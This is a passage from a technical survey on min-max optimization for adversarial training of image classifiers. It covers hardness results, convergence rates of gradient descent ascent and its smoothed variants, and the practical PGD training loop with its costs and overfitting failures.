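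In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled this question in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard even when θ and δ each range over their own hypercube, which is what an ℓ∞ ball is after shifting and rescaling. Their function encodes a logic circuit in which each node has one block of the minimiser's variables and a matching block of the maximiser's. The node's value is 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together. Because the minimiser and maximiser have opposed aims, the function cannot force every gate to work, so Bernasconi and Castiglioni embedded a second PPAD-hard problem in each node. At any stationary pair, either all the gates work and the variables give a solution to the circuit problem, or some gate fails and its variables solve the embedded problem.

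This proof assumes that the algorithm can read a full description of *f*, and it does not rule out a method that makes few queries but computes for a long time between them. The May paper by Bernasconi and colleagues ruled out such a method by proving that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the dimension *d*, even when 1/ε grows only polynomially with *d*. In June the same four researchers proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) that the problem is PPAD-hard even for polynomials of degree two in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms.

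*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) gives each player a single variable. It measures the error ε by how far one projected step of simultaneous descent and ascent would move the two variables. Finding an approximate solution is then CLS-hard. CLS, which Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced in *Continuous Local Search*, covers problems in which a continuous rule keeps improving a continuous score until no further improvement is possible. It lies inside PPAD, so CLS-hardness is weaker than PPAD-hardness, but it still makes an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of correct digits very unlikely. Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that any deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/√ε queries, which is on the order of 10,000 for ε = 10⁻⁸. The exponential bounds need the number of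 variables to grow, because checking a grid of points with spacing of order ε solves a two-variable problem in order 1/ε² queries.

### What worst-case hardness means for a network

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem shows that every polynomial-time method fails on *some* smooth function, unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. They present this as a fundamental reason why practitioners struggle with adversarial training and with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. The theorem doesn't establish that, because the functions in these proofs encode circuits or long paths, and none of them is the training loss of a network on a dataset. Adversarial training also has structure that the hard functions may lack, since each image's δ_j affects only one term of the average. Minimising a nonconvex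 loss to its global minimum is NP-hard too, yet SGD still trains useful networks.

Under these results, no proof can guarantee that gradient steps reach a stationary pair in polynomial time for every smooth loss with separate constraint sets. A convergence theorem for adversarial training therefore needs an assumption beyond smoothness, and the quadratic result shows that a simple formula for the loss would not be enough. The theorem then applies to a network only if the extra assumption is true of that network.

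### Four assumptions about the attacker's problem

The usual assumptions leave *f* nonconvex in θ and restrict how it depends on δ:

- **Strong concavity.** For some μ > 0, f(θ, δ) + (μ/2)‖δ‖² is concave in δ. There is then exactly one worst perturbation and Φ has no kinks. The ratio κ = L/μ is the condition number.
- **Concavity.** The same holds with μ = 0. Every local maximum is a global one, but several perturbations may tie, so Φ can have kinks.
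- **The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition.** For some μ > 0, ‖∇_δ f(θ, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ(Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ)). The gradient can vanish only where the loss is at its maximum, but *f* need not be concave. If δ must stay in a ball, the condition applies to the part of the gradient that the boundary does not block.
- **One-point concavity.** For a worst perturbation δ⋆, f(θ, δ⋆) − f(θ, δ) ≤ ∇_δ f(θ, δ) · (δ⋆ − δ). A concave function satisfies this inequality between any two points, and here it has to hold only towards δ⋆.

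Under any of the four, gradient ascent on δ cannot come to rest at a perturbation that is not the worst one.

The linear classifier from the previous section, with θ = (2, −1), a = (1, 0.5) and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25, fails three of these tests. Its loss is convex in δ, which rules out both kinds of concavity. One-point concavity also fails. The loss at δ = 0 is 0.201, and linear extrapolation from there to the worst corner adds 0.137, giving 0.338, but the actual loss at that corner is 0.387. The PL condition does hold, because everywhere except at the worst corner, at least one coordinate of δ can still move in the direction that raises the loss, and the derivative in that coordinate is at least 0.095 in magnitude.

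A network with just two ReLU units can violate the PL condition too. For example, a single input with a perturbation |δ| ≤ 0.5 can have a margin of 1 − max(0, δ) − 2 max(0, −δ). Ascent from a small positive δ stops at the boundary δ = 0.5, where the logistic loss is 0.474, but the worst perturbation is δ = −0.5, where the loss is 0.693. All four assumptions fail here, and the same problem can arise in many more ways in a network with thousands of units. On real networks, attacks from different starting points reach similar losses, which suggests that ascent seldom ends much below the best value it can find. This does not establish the PL condition, since all the attempts may miss a higher maximum.

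Lin and colleagues list adversarial training among nonconvex-concave problems, whereas Daskalakis and colleagues count it as nonconvex-nonconcave. The linear example shows that the second description is correct for perturbations of the input. The problem can be made concave by fixing a finite list of perturbations for each image and letting the attacker choose the probability of using each. The expected loss is linear in those probabilities, and its maximum equals the largest loss on the list. Polynomial-time guarantees then apply, but they cover only the perturbations on the list.

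Dong and colleagues drop the requirement that a stationary δ be a maximiser. In the unconstrained version, their main condition is that the matrix of second derivatives in δ has no zero eigenvalue wherever the gradient in δ is zero, and they also assume a compactness condition. Under these conditions, their method finds a stationary pair in about as many steps as gradient descent needs for minimisation. The serious drawback for robust training is that the δ it returns may be a local minimum of the loss, as in the regression example where the loss was 0 and the worst case was 12.5.

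### Penalising the perturbation instead of bounding it

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, changed the problem so that strong concavity holds by design. They removed the hard limit on δ and charged the attacker for its size. With a squared Euclidean penalty, the inner problem becomes

max over δ of [ ℓ(θ; a + δ, b) − (λ/2)‖δ‖² ]

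Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L_δ times the distance moved. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L_δ in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by λ. If λ > L_δ, the inner problem is strongly concave with μ = λ − L_δ, which Dong and colleagues also use in their method. Gradient ascent then finds the unique maximiser efficiently.

The penalised maximum still gives an upper bound on the worst loss in an ℓ2 ball of radius *r*. Any δ in that ball incurs a penalty of at most λr²/2, so its loss is at most the penalised maximum plus λr²/2.

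For the linear classifier, L_δ is at most 1.25, a quarter of the squared length of θ. With λ = 2, the attacker's best choice is δ = (−0.347, 0.173). The loss there is 0.426 and the penalty is 0.150, so the penalised maximum is 0.276. For r = 0.25 the bound is 0.338, close to the exact worst-case loss of 0.329. With λ = 10, the attacker moves the input by only 0.044, and the bound for the same r rises to 0.523. A network whose loss curves sharply needs a large λ, so the method trains it on very small perturbations and gives a loose guarantee for larger ones. Sinha and colleagues claim only moderate levels of robustness.

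The method also needs a finite L_δ. A ReLU network has none because its gradient is discontinuous, so Sinha and colleagues use smooth activation functions. Even then, L_δ depends on θ, so a penalty large enough at the start of training may be too small later.

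## How does gradient descent ascent solve it, and how fast?

If θ is fixed and the loss is strongly concave in δ or satisfies the PL condition, gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation. During training, θ changes too. Gradient descent ascent (GDA) updates θ to lower the loss and δ to raise it, and whether it converges depends largely on how fast δ moves relative to θ.

### Three versions of the update

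Let η be the descent step size and ρη the ascent step size, so that ρ is the timescale ratio. Simultaneous GDA computes both gradients at the same point:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇_θ f(θ_t, δ_t)

δ_{t+1} = Proj[ δ_t + ρη ∇_δ f(θ_t, δ_t) ]

Proj moves a perturbation outside the allowed set to the nearest allowed one. Alternating GDA differs only in using θ_{t+1} in the second line. Multi-step GDA takes several ascent steps for each descent step, and with enough ascent steps it becomes ordinary gradient descent on the value function Φ. Stochastic GDA (SGDA) replaces each gradient with an average over M random samples.

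### Why the attacker has to move faster

The simplest example of failure is f(θ, δ) = θδ with no limits on either variable. With infinitely small steps and ρ = 1, the point (θ, δ) circles the origin at a constant distance. A simultaneous step of finite size follows the tangent to that circle, so it ends slightly outside. With both step sizes at 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01^50, or about 1.64. Taking smaller steps slows the spiral but doesn't stop it, and changing the timescale ratio doesn't stop it either. Alternating steps of 0.1 keep θ² + δ² − 0.1θδ constant, so the distance varies by about 5% and the path never approaches the origin.

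In that example Φ is infinite everywhere except at θ = 0. A better-behaved problem is

f(θ, δ) = −θ²/2 + θδ − δ²/4

For fixed θ the worst δ is 2θ, which gives the convex function Φ(θ) = θ²/2. Gradient descent on Φ would minimise it easily. GDA instead uses ∇_θ f = δ − θ, which equals θ, the correct slope of Φ, only when δ = 2θ. When θ is positive and δ is smaller than θ, this gradient has the wrong sign, and the descent step moves θ away from the minimum. Starting at θ = 1 and δ = 0, a step with η = 0.1 takes θ to 1.1.

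To find how fast δ must move, consider very small steps. Per unit of η, θ changes by θ − δ and δ changes by ρ(θ − δ/2). The matrix of this linear system is

[ 1, −1 ; ρ, −ρ/2 ]

Its determinant is ρ/2, which is positive, so the system converges exactly when its trace, 1 − ρ/2, is negative. GDA with small steps therefore diverges when ρ < 2 and converges when ρ > 2. With η = 0.1, a hundred simultaneous steps enlarge the oscillation about fifteenfold at ρ = 1 and shrink it to about 1.5% of its initial size at ρ = 4. Taking more ascent steps per descent step has much the same effect as increasing the ratio. If both step sizes are 0.1, GDA diverges with one ascent step per descent step and converges slowly with two.

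### How the convergence proof works

Lin and colleagues proved that a large enough ratio makes simultaneous GDA converge whenever *f* is L-smooth and strongly concave in δ. Their proof uses two facts. The worst perturbation δ⋆(θ) moves at most κ times as far as θ does, and the gradient of Φ is ∇_θ f(θ, δ⋆(θ)). Let e_t be the squared distance between the current δ_t and δ⋆(θ_t).

1. **Descent on Φ.** GDA uses the gradient at δ_t instead of δ⋆(θ_t), and by smoothness the error is at most L√e_t. The usual analysis of gradient descent with an inexact gradient then gives, for fixed numbers c and C,

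   Φ(θ_T) − Φ(θ_0) ≤ −cη Σ ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖² + CηL² Σ e_t

2. **Tracking the maximiser.** If θ stood still, an ascent step of size 1/L would shrink e_t by a factor of about 1 − 1/κ. But θ moves, and δ⋆ moves with it. Together these effects give

   e_{t+1} ≤ γe_t + β‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖²

   where 1 − γ is of order 1/κ and β is of order κ³η².

3. **Combining the two.** Adding up the recursion over all steps bounds Σ e_t by a multiple of κe_0 + κ⁴η² Σ ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖². In the descent inequality, the tracking error is then harmless if L²κ⁴η² is a small constant, which means η of order 1/(κ²L).

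With an ascent step of order 1/L, the ratio ρ comes out at order κ². If Δ is the amount by which Φ(θ_0) exceeds the minimum of Φ, and D is the diameter of the set of allowed perturbations, then the number of steps needed for ‖∇Φ‖ ≤ ε is of order

(κ²LΔ + κL²D²)/ε²

or κ²/ε² for short. In the quadratic example κ is about 3.6 and κ² about 13, so the sufficient ratio is several times the true threshold of 2. The guarantee applies to an iterate drawn at random from the whole run, and the last one may be worse.

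Solving the attacker's problem almost completely before each descent step takes about the same total number of gradient steps. Since Φ is smooth with a constant of order κL, descent can use step sizes of order 1/(κL) and needs only order κ/ε² steps. Each of these requires order κ ascent steps, up to a logarithmic factor, which brings the total to about κ²/ε².

Lin and colleagues also compared the two approaches on neural networks, using the penalised training of Sinha and colleagues on two sets of small greyscale images and on CIFAR-10. One method took 20 ascent steps per descent step, with both step sizes at 0.001. The other, GDA, kept the ascent step size at 0.001 and cut the descent step size to 0.00005, a ratio of 20. GDA reached higher test accuracy in the same time on all three datasets, with the largest lead on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues chose the ratio without measuring κ, so the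 experiment supports two-timescale GDA as a practical method but does not test the κ² rule.

### What noise and ties add to the cost

With stochastic gradients, the ascent step follows the noise as well as the signal. Lin and colleagues keep the same step sizes and average each gradient over a batch of size

M of order max(1, κσ²/ε²)

where σ² bounds the variance of a single-sample gradient. The number of steps stays at order κ²/ε², and the number of sampled gradients rises to order κ³σ²/ε⁴. Leaving out constants, κ = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1 would mean 10,000 steps with 1,000 samples each. With one sample per step, their proof gives only κ³/ε⁵, and they left open whether the large batch was necessary.

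Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, proved that alternating SGDA can reach the 1/ε⁴ rate with a single sample per update. It needs order κ⁴/ε⁴ samples in total, a factor of κ more than the earlier bound, but the result requires only the PL condition in δ.

If *f* is concave in δ but not strongly concave, the worst perturbation can jump, as it does at θ = 0 in the earlier example θδ with δ in [−1, 1]. The distance from δ_t to the maximiser is then no use as a measure of progress, so Lin and colleagues track the shortfall in loss, Φ(θ_t) − f(θ_t, δ_t). They divide the run into blocks of B steps, and within each block they compare δ_t with the perturbation that was worst at the start of the block. Suppose that the loss changes by at most G times the distance θ moves. The average shortfall is then at most of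 order

LD²/B + ηG²B

The first term is the time ascent needs to approach a fixed target, averaged over the block. The second arises because the target changes as θ moves. For the proof to work, both must be about ε²/L, which forces B to be of order 1/ε² and η of order ε⁴. Each step lowers the Moreau envelope of Φ by about ηε² until the envelope's gradient is smaller than ε, so the method takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps. With stochastic gradients, the ascent step size must also shrink to order ε², and the number of steps rises to order 1/ε⁸, although each step can use a single sample.

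Halving ε multiplies the bound for strongly concave problems by 4 with exact gradients and by 16 with stochastic ones. For problems that are concave but not strongly concave, the factors are 64 with exact gradients and 256 with stochastic ones.

The outward spiral is consistent with the concave theorem, which covers θδ with δ in [−1, 1]. The theorem guarantees only that θ is nearly stationary for Φ at some point in the run, and δ may still be moving a great deal then.

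In *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025) simplified the proofs and extended them to losses with kinks, with ReLU networks in mind. Their extension still assumes that *f* is weakly convex in θ, so its slope may jump up but not down as θ increases. A classifier whose margin is a single ReLU unit, max(0, θ), violates this assumption because the slope of its logistic loss drops from 0 to −0.5 as θ passes zero.

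### Why smoothed GDA does better

A better proof could not improve GDA's 1/ε⁶ rate. Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved lower bounds for GDA and two related methods in *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems*. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) compare single-loop methods in *Smoothing Meets Perturbation* and list matching upper and lower bounds of 1/ε⁶ for two-timescale GDA. They explain that GDA is slow because it behaves like an inexact subgradient method on Φ, and the kinks of Φ force such a method to take very small steps.

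Smoothed GDA avoids the kinks by adding a third variable. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, introduced a centre *z*, which has the same dimension as θ and trails behind it, and a penalty for moving away from it:

K(θ, δ; z) = f(θ, δ) + (p/2)‖θ − z‖²

Each iteration makes three small moves:

1. θ takes a descent step on K.
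2. δ takes an ascent step on K at the new θ.
3. The centre moves a fraction β of the way towards θ, so z ← z + β(θ − z).

If β = 1, the centre *z* equals θ at the start of every iteration, so the penalty has no gradient there and the method is ordinary alternating GDA. If β is small, the centre barely moves while θ and δ adjust. If p > L, the penalty makes K strongly convex in θ, so for a fixed centre the problem is convex-concave, and θ and δ can settle near its Nash point. The value of that problem, as a function of *z*, is a smooth Moreau envelope of Φ, and slowly moving the centre amounts to gradient descent on it.

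On f(θ, δ) = θδ, alternating GDA circles the origin forever. With p = 4, β = 0.1 and the same step sizes of 0.1, the smoothed method shrinks the oscillation to about 42% of its initial size in 100 steps.

Under concavity, smoothed GDA needs order 1/ε⁴ steps with exact gradients. When the loss is the largest of finitely many smooth functions, Zhang and colleagues proved that order 1/ε² steps are enough under some regularity conditions, the same order as for plain minimisation. Robust training against a fixed list of attacks can take this form. For PL problems, Yang and colleagues proved rates of κ/ε² with exact gradients and κ²/ε⁴ with single samples. Compared with their rates for alternating GDA, smoothing removes one factor of κ with exact gradients and two with single samples.

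Another remedy is to subtract a small multiple of ‖δ‖² from the loss, which makes any concave problem strongly concave. Li and colleagues showed that this also achieves a rate of 1/ε⁴, but only for finding a stationary pair (θ, δ). Reaching a stationary point of Φ, a stronger goal, still takes 1/ε⁶ steps. Under concavity, the conversion between the two goals that Lin and colleagues proved requires a pair accurate to ε² to guarantee accuracy ε for Φ. Combining smoothing with subtraction reduces the number of steps to 1/ε³ for a stationary pair, but Φ takes 1/ε⁴ steps, the same as with smoothing alone.

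### Cycles and slow progress under the PL condition

The PL condition is the most plausible of the usual assumptions for neural networks, because it doesn't require the loss to be concave in δ. In minimisation, the condition is enough to make gradient descent converge. Minimax problems have a two-sided version, in which *f* satisfies the PL condition in θ and −*f* satisfies it in δ. *Faster Stochastic Algorithms for Minimax Optimization under Polyak–Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2023) cites a proof that alternating GDA then converges to a saddle point at a linear rate, so the error falls by a constant factor per step.

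A counterexample from February 2026 seems to contradict this. *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) constructs a smooth function on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the two-sided condition and has a single critical point, at the origin. From a region of starting points, the dynamics follow a closed loop around the origin and never approach it. The same happens in a modified example that is strongly convex in θ.

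The difference is that Mourrat studies GDA in continuous time with θ and δ moving equally fast, whereas in the convergence proofs one variable moves much faster than the other. Mourrat also proves that the equal-speed dynamics converge if they start close enough to the saddle point.

Loops are possible because the PL condition restricts each partial gradient separately. If *f* is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in δ, the combined motion always has a component towards the saddle point, so the distance to it falls. The PL condition does not guarantee this. Near the origin, Mourrat's function is a quadratic on which the dynamics spiral inwards. Further out, Mourrat gradually changes the function until the motion keeps a certain norm of (θ, δ) constant, so the path forms a closed loop.

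Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, carried the idea over to discrete steps in October and determined how large the ratio has to be. The paper assumes the PL condition in δ only, a fixed ratio and step sizes that never increase. Under these conditions, the number of steps SGDA needs is exactly of order

κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴

for both simultaneous and alternating updates, leaving out the factor LΔ. The upper bound was largely known. The lower bound comes from two constructions, one for small ratios and one for large.

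For ratios below a small multiple of κ², Ha builds a problem in which GDA cycles even with exact gradients. The minimised variable θ is a point in the plane, and Φ is half its squared distance from the origin, which is easy to minimise. The attacker's main variable would point in the same direction as θ at its best response, but auxiliary variables keep it a quarter-turn behind, without changing the maximum or breaking the PL condition. The gradient for θ then points along a circle around the origin instead of towards the centre, so θ keeps circling indefinitely. Unlike Mourrat's loops, this cycle attracts nearby paths, so it persists when the steps have finite size. GDA therefore has no general guarantee of convergence at ratios of smaller order than κ².

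For larger ratios, the hard problem has two independent parts. In the first, a long corridor, Φ falls at a constant slope. The descent step is the ascent step divided by ρ, so θ needs many steps, or large ones, to reach the end of the corridor. The second part amplifies noise. A random error in one ascent step displaces the attacker's variables for a while, and meanwhile they push θ away from its minimum. If ρ is well above κ², θ takes about ρ/κ² times as long to return as it took to be pushed away.

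Let S be the sum of the ascent step sizes over a run of T steps. Ignoring constants, the corridor keeps the average squared gradient above ρΔ/S, and the noise keeps it above κ⁴Lσ²S/(ρT). Larger steps reduce the first bound and raise the second. Their product is κ⁴LΔσ²/T for any S and ρ, so the larger of the two is always at least κ²σ√(LΔ/T). Setting this equal to ε² gives the term κ⁴σ²/ε⁴. Larger batches don't reduce the total number of samples, because averaging M samples divides the variance by M but multiplies the samples per step by M.

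This is consistent with the κ³/ε⁴ rate for large-batch SGDA, which assumes strong concavity. The necessary ratio may also be smaller under that assumption. Ha cites an earlier analysis showing that, for strongly concave problems, a ratio of order κ is enough for convergence near a solution, and that GDA can fail below that order. For PL problems, though, smoothed GDA is better than any SGDA of the kind Ha studies. At κ = 100, the noise terms in their rates differ by a factor of 10,000.

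### Whether the 2026 methods close the gap

For concave problems with stochastic gradients, SGDA's 1/ε⁸ was for years well behind the 1/ε⁶ of the best known method, which solved a subproblem inside each outer iteration. *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reached 1/ε⁶ without an inner loop. Its method, SPDE, combines a moving centre like that of smoothed GDA with momentum on δ and an extragradient step, which makes a trial move, then returns to the starting point and moves with the gradient measured at the trial point. On f(θ, δ) = θδ, 100 extragradient steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance from the origin by 39%, while 100 simultaneous steps of the same size increase it by 64%.

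Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved that methods of this general type cannot improve on that exponent, because they need order 1/ε⁶ stochastic gradients in the worst case. The bound covers algorithms that leave a coordinate at zero until some gradient has had a nonzero entry there. In their hard problem, the coordinates of θ form a chain, and information about the next coordinate has to pass through a block of δ's coordinates. Noise hides most of these transitions, so the algorithm needs many samples to make one step of progress.

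The upper and lower bounds for finding stationary points of Φ therefore match in their dependence on ε. For stationary pairs, SPDE needs 1/ε⁵, and the lower bound of Wu, Gu and Yang does not apply there. SPDE also needs large batches in at least some settings. To find a stationary pair in a strongly concave problem, it takes order √κ/ε² iterations and κ/ε⁴ gradients, so it averages order √κ/ε² samples in each iteration.

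With exact gradients, the optimal rates for both goals are known. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) gives a method that needs 1/ε³ gradients for Φ and 1/ε^2.5 for a stationary pair, with matching lower bounds for each. For strongly concave problems with noise, *Sharp Fresh-Gradient Complexity of Nonconvex–Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the best possible leading term is κσ²/ε⁴, up to logarithms. SPDE attains this order, and the bound for SGDA is κ² times larger.

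For small ε, the table gives the order of the number of gradients needed to make Φ stationary, omitting σ and the other constants.

| Attacker's problem | Gradients | GDA or SGDA | Smoothed GDA | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Exact | κ²/ε² | κ/ε² | √κ/ε² |
| Strongly concave | Stochastic | κ³/ε⁴ | κ²/ε⁴ | κ/ε⁴ |
| PL | Exact | κ²/ε² | κ/ε² | κ/ε² |
| PL | Stochastic | κ⁴/ε⁴ | κ²/ε⁴ | between κ/ε⁴ and κ²/ε⁴ |
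| Concave | Exact | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε³ |
| Concave | Stochastic | 1/ε⁸ | – | 1/ε⁶ |

The stochastic rows assume that every gradient comes from a fresh random sample. A training set is finite, so an algorithm can return to the same example and measure how its gradient has changed, which removes much of the noise. *Near-Optimal Complexity of Finite-Sum Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) showed that for N examples and κ up to √N, the optimal complexity under strong concavity is of order N + √N κ/ε², up to logarithms. For small ε this is far below κ/ε⁴.

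## How are neural networks adversarially trained on one machine?

The convergence proofs for GDA apply when δ carries over from one step to the next. But the usual way to train a robust image classifier, projected gradient descent (PGD) training, builds a new perturbation each time an image comes up, uses it for one update of θ and then discards it.

### The standard loop

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius *r*, one training step goes as follows:

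1. Draw a mini-batch of examples (a, b).
2. Start each image's δ at a random point in the ball.
3. With θ fixed, repeat *k* times: δ ← Proj[ δ + α sign(∇_δ ℓ(θ; a + δ, b)) ]
4. Average the gradient of the loss with respect to θ over the perturbed images, and take one descent step.

Here Proj clips every entry of δ to between −r and r. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss. Because each step uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel moves by the same α however small its gradient is. Mądry and colleagues preferred this because it makes the step size easier to choose. On CIFAR-10 they used k = 7, α = 2/255 and r = 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the same α with k = 10, which is now common practice on that dataset. A pixel can move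 by up to 14/255 in seven steps, slightly less than the ball's width of 16/255, and can cross the ball in ten.

The linear classifier from earlier, with θ = (2, −1), a = (1, 0.5), b = 1 and r = 0.25, illustrates the loop. Let α be a quarter of r, and suppose that the random start is δ = (0.1, −0.2). By chance, this perturbation lowers the loss from its clean value of 0.201 to 0.139. One step raises the loss only to 0.166. After seven steps, δ is (−0.25, 0.2375) and the loss is 0.383, slightly below the maximum of 0.387.

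### What the attack costs

A gradient pass runs the network forward to compute the loss and backward to differentiate it. Each of the k attack steps needs one pass and the update of θ needs another, so a training step takes k + 1 passes. The attack passes take somewhat less compute because they skip the weight gradients. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that the forward pass, the gradients passed back through the layers, and the weight gradients each take one unit of compute. An ordinary training step then takes three units and an attack step takes two.

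| Attack steps k | Gradient passes | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten-step training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. The count used here also comes to nine once it includes the clean images, which their loss function, TRADES, also processes.

### How this differs from two-timescale GDA

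Two-timescale GDA keeps a running estimate δ of the worst perturbation and changes θ slowly enough for δ to keep up. PGD training instead restarts δ at a random point for every batch and takes *k* steps towards the maximiser. Slowing down θ does not help the attack, so the timescale ratio ρ loses its role. The method is closer to gradient descent on Φ with an inexact gradient, whose error size depends on *k*.

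Starting δ afresh each time avoids several practical problems. With batches of 100 images, θ changes 500 times between uses of the same CIFAR-10 image, so a stored δ would be badly out of date. The random crops and flips in most training pipelines would also misalign a stored δ with its image. Storage is manageable for CIFAR-10, but a perturbation for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, would fill about 770 gigabytes.

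Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, kept the perturbations throughout training and updated them alongside θ. Their method penalizes each perturbation that leaves the ball, increasing the penalty for as long as it stays outside, instead of projecting it back. They proved convergence for losses that are convex in θ and strictly concave in δ, and acknowledged that neural network losses are neither. In their experiments, the method achieved significant robustness with less computation than PGD training.

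### The 2017 experiments

There is no proof that a few gradient steps come close to the worst perturbation of a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues tested it. They took five test images each from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ran the attack on each image from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers, and they were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The end points were separate maxima, since the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but conceded that there could be isolated higher maxima that such attacks rarely find.

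This result is also why the standard loop uses only one random start per image. If most starts lead to about the same loss, repeating the attack within a batch wastes computation, and the image gets a new start in the next epoch anyway.

Stronger attacks still lowered accuracy at test time. The CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step attacks, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. The MNIST network was trained against 40-step attacks with r = 0.3, a radius far too large for photographs. It classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, 93.2% under 40 steps from a single start and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of twenty starts.

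Mądry and colleagues also found that robust training needs larger networks. A robust classifier has to be right throughout the ball around each training image, not just at the image itself, which can require a more complicated decision boundary. They began with a digit classifier whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters, then kept doubling its size. Even small networks reached good accuracy with ordinary training, but with PGD training they learned to assign every digit to the same class. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked training images fell. For CIFAR-10 they made a standard residual network ten times wider.

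### One-step and free training

The version of the loop that needs the least computation sets k = 1. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which treats the loss as linear, starts at δ = 0 and moves each pixel by the full *r*. In 2020 Wong and colleagues revived this kind of training by adding a random start and several techniques to speed it up. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the RobustBench score of their CIFAR-10 network as 43.21%. Mądry and colleagues had reported a similar figure against a weaker attack, for a network trained with four times as many gradient passes per update.

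"Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the gradients with respect to both θ and the input from a single backward pass, whereas the standard loop uses only one of them. It repeats each mini-batch *m* times in a row, each time taking a descent step on θ and an ascent step on δ. Dividing the number of epochs by *m* keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. For those *m* steps the procedure is simultaneous GDA, which makes it the popular method closest to the theory. Its drawback is that θ takes *m* consecutive steps on the same images. Esfandiari and colleagues describe its results as comparable with the best of the time.

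Training can also use weak attacks for most epochs if it uses stronger ones at the end. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ImageNet classifiers for 200 epochs on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, then for 20 epochs at full size. With three-step attacks in the second stage, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was nearly the same whether the first stage used one, two or three steps (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%). Cutting the second stage's attacks to one step lowered it to 50.6%. These results are for r = 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 radius. A linear approximation of the loss is more accurate at this smaller radius.

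### Catastrophic overfitting

At larger radii, one-step training can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes very good at resisting the one-step attack but loses its resistance to every stronger one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) documents this for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Plain one-step training gave 61.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at r = 4/255 but 0.00% at r = 8/255, where clean accuracy was still 84.89%. Adding a random start raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 35.77%, but it still fell to zero at a larger radius.

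A one-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose r = 0.25 and a classifier's margin falls steadily from 1 at δ = 0 to −1 at δ = 0.125, then rises back to 1 at δ = 0.25. The loss increases with δ at zero, so the one-step attack jumps to δ = 0.25, where the logistic loss is 0.313, the same as for the clean input. At δ = 0.125, the classifier is wrong and the loss is 1.313. Training on the one-step attack does not penalize this error, and even favours bending the loss so that the attack lands where the loss is low. Mądry and colleagues had seen an early form of the problem, in which networks trained on one-step attacks at a large radius had no resistance to PGD.

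The training loss drops sharply when this failure happens, so trainers can't detect the failure from the loss. They can catch it by testing regularly with a multi-step attack. Changing how the single attack step is computed also helps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes computing it for a different norm, and the resulting network had 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack at r = 8/255. The same network had 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, almost nine points higher.

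### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects multi-step training. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. The usual remedy is to keep the parameters from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem on ImageNet even with synthetic images added. The loss began to oscillate and overfitting followed, so they changed the training strategy to limit it.

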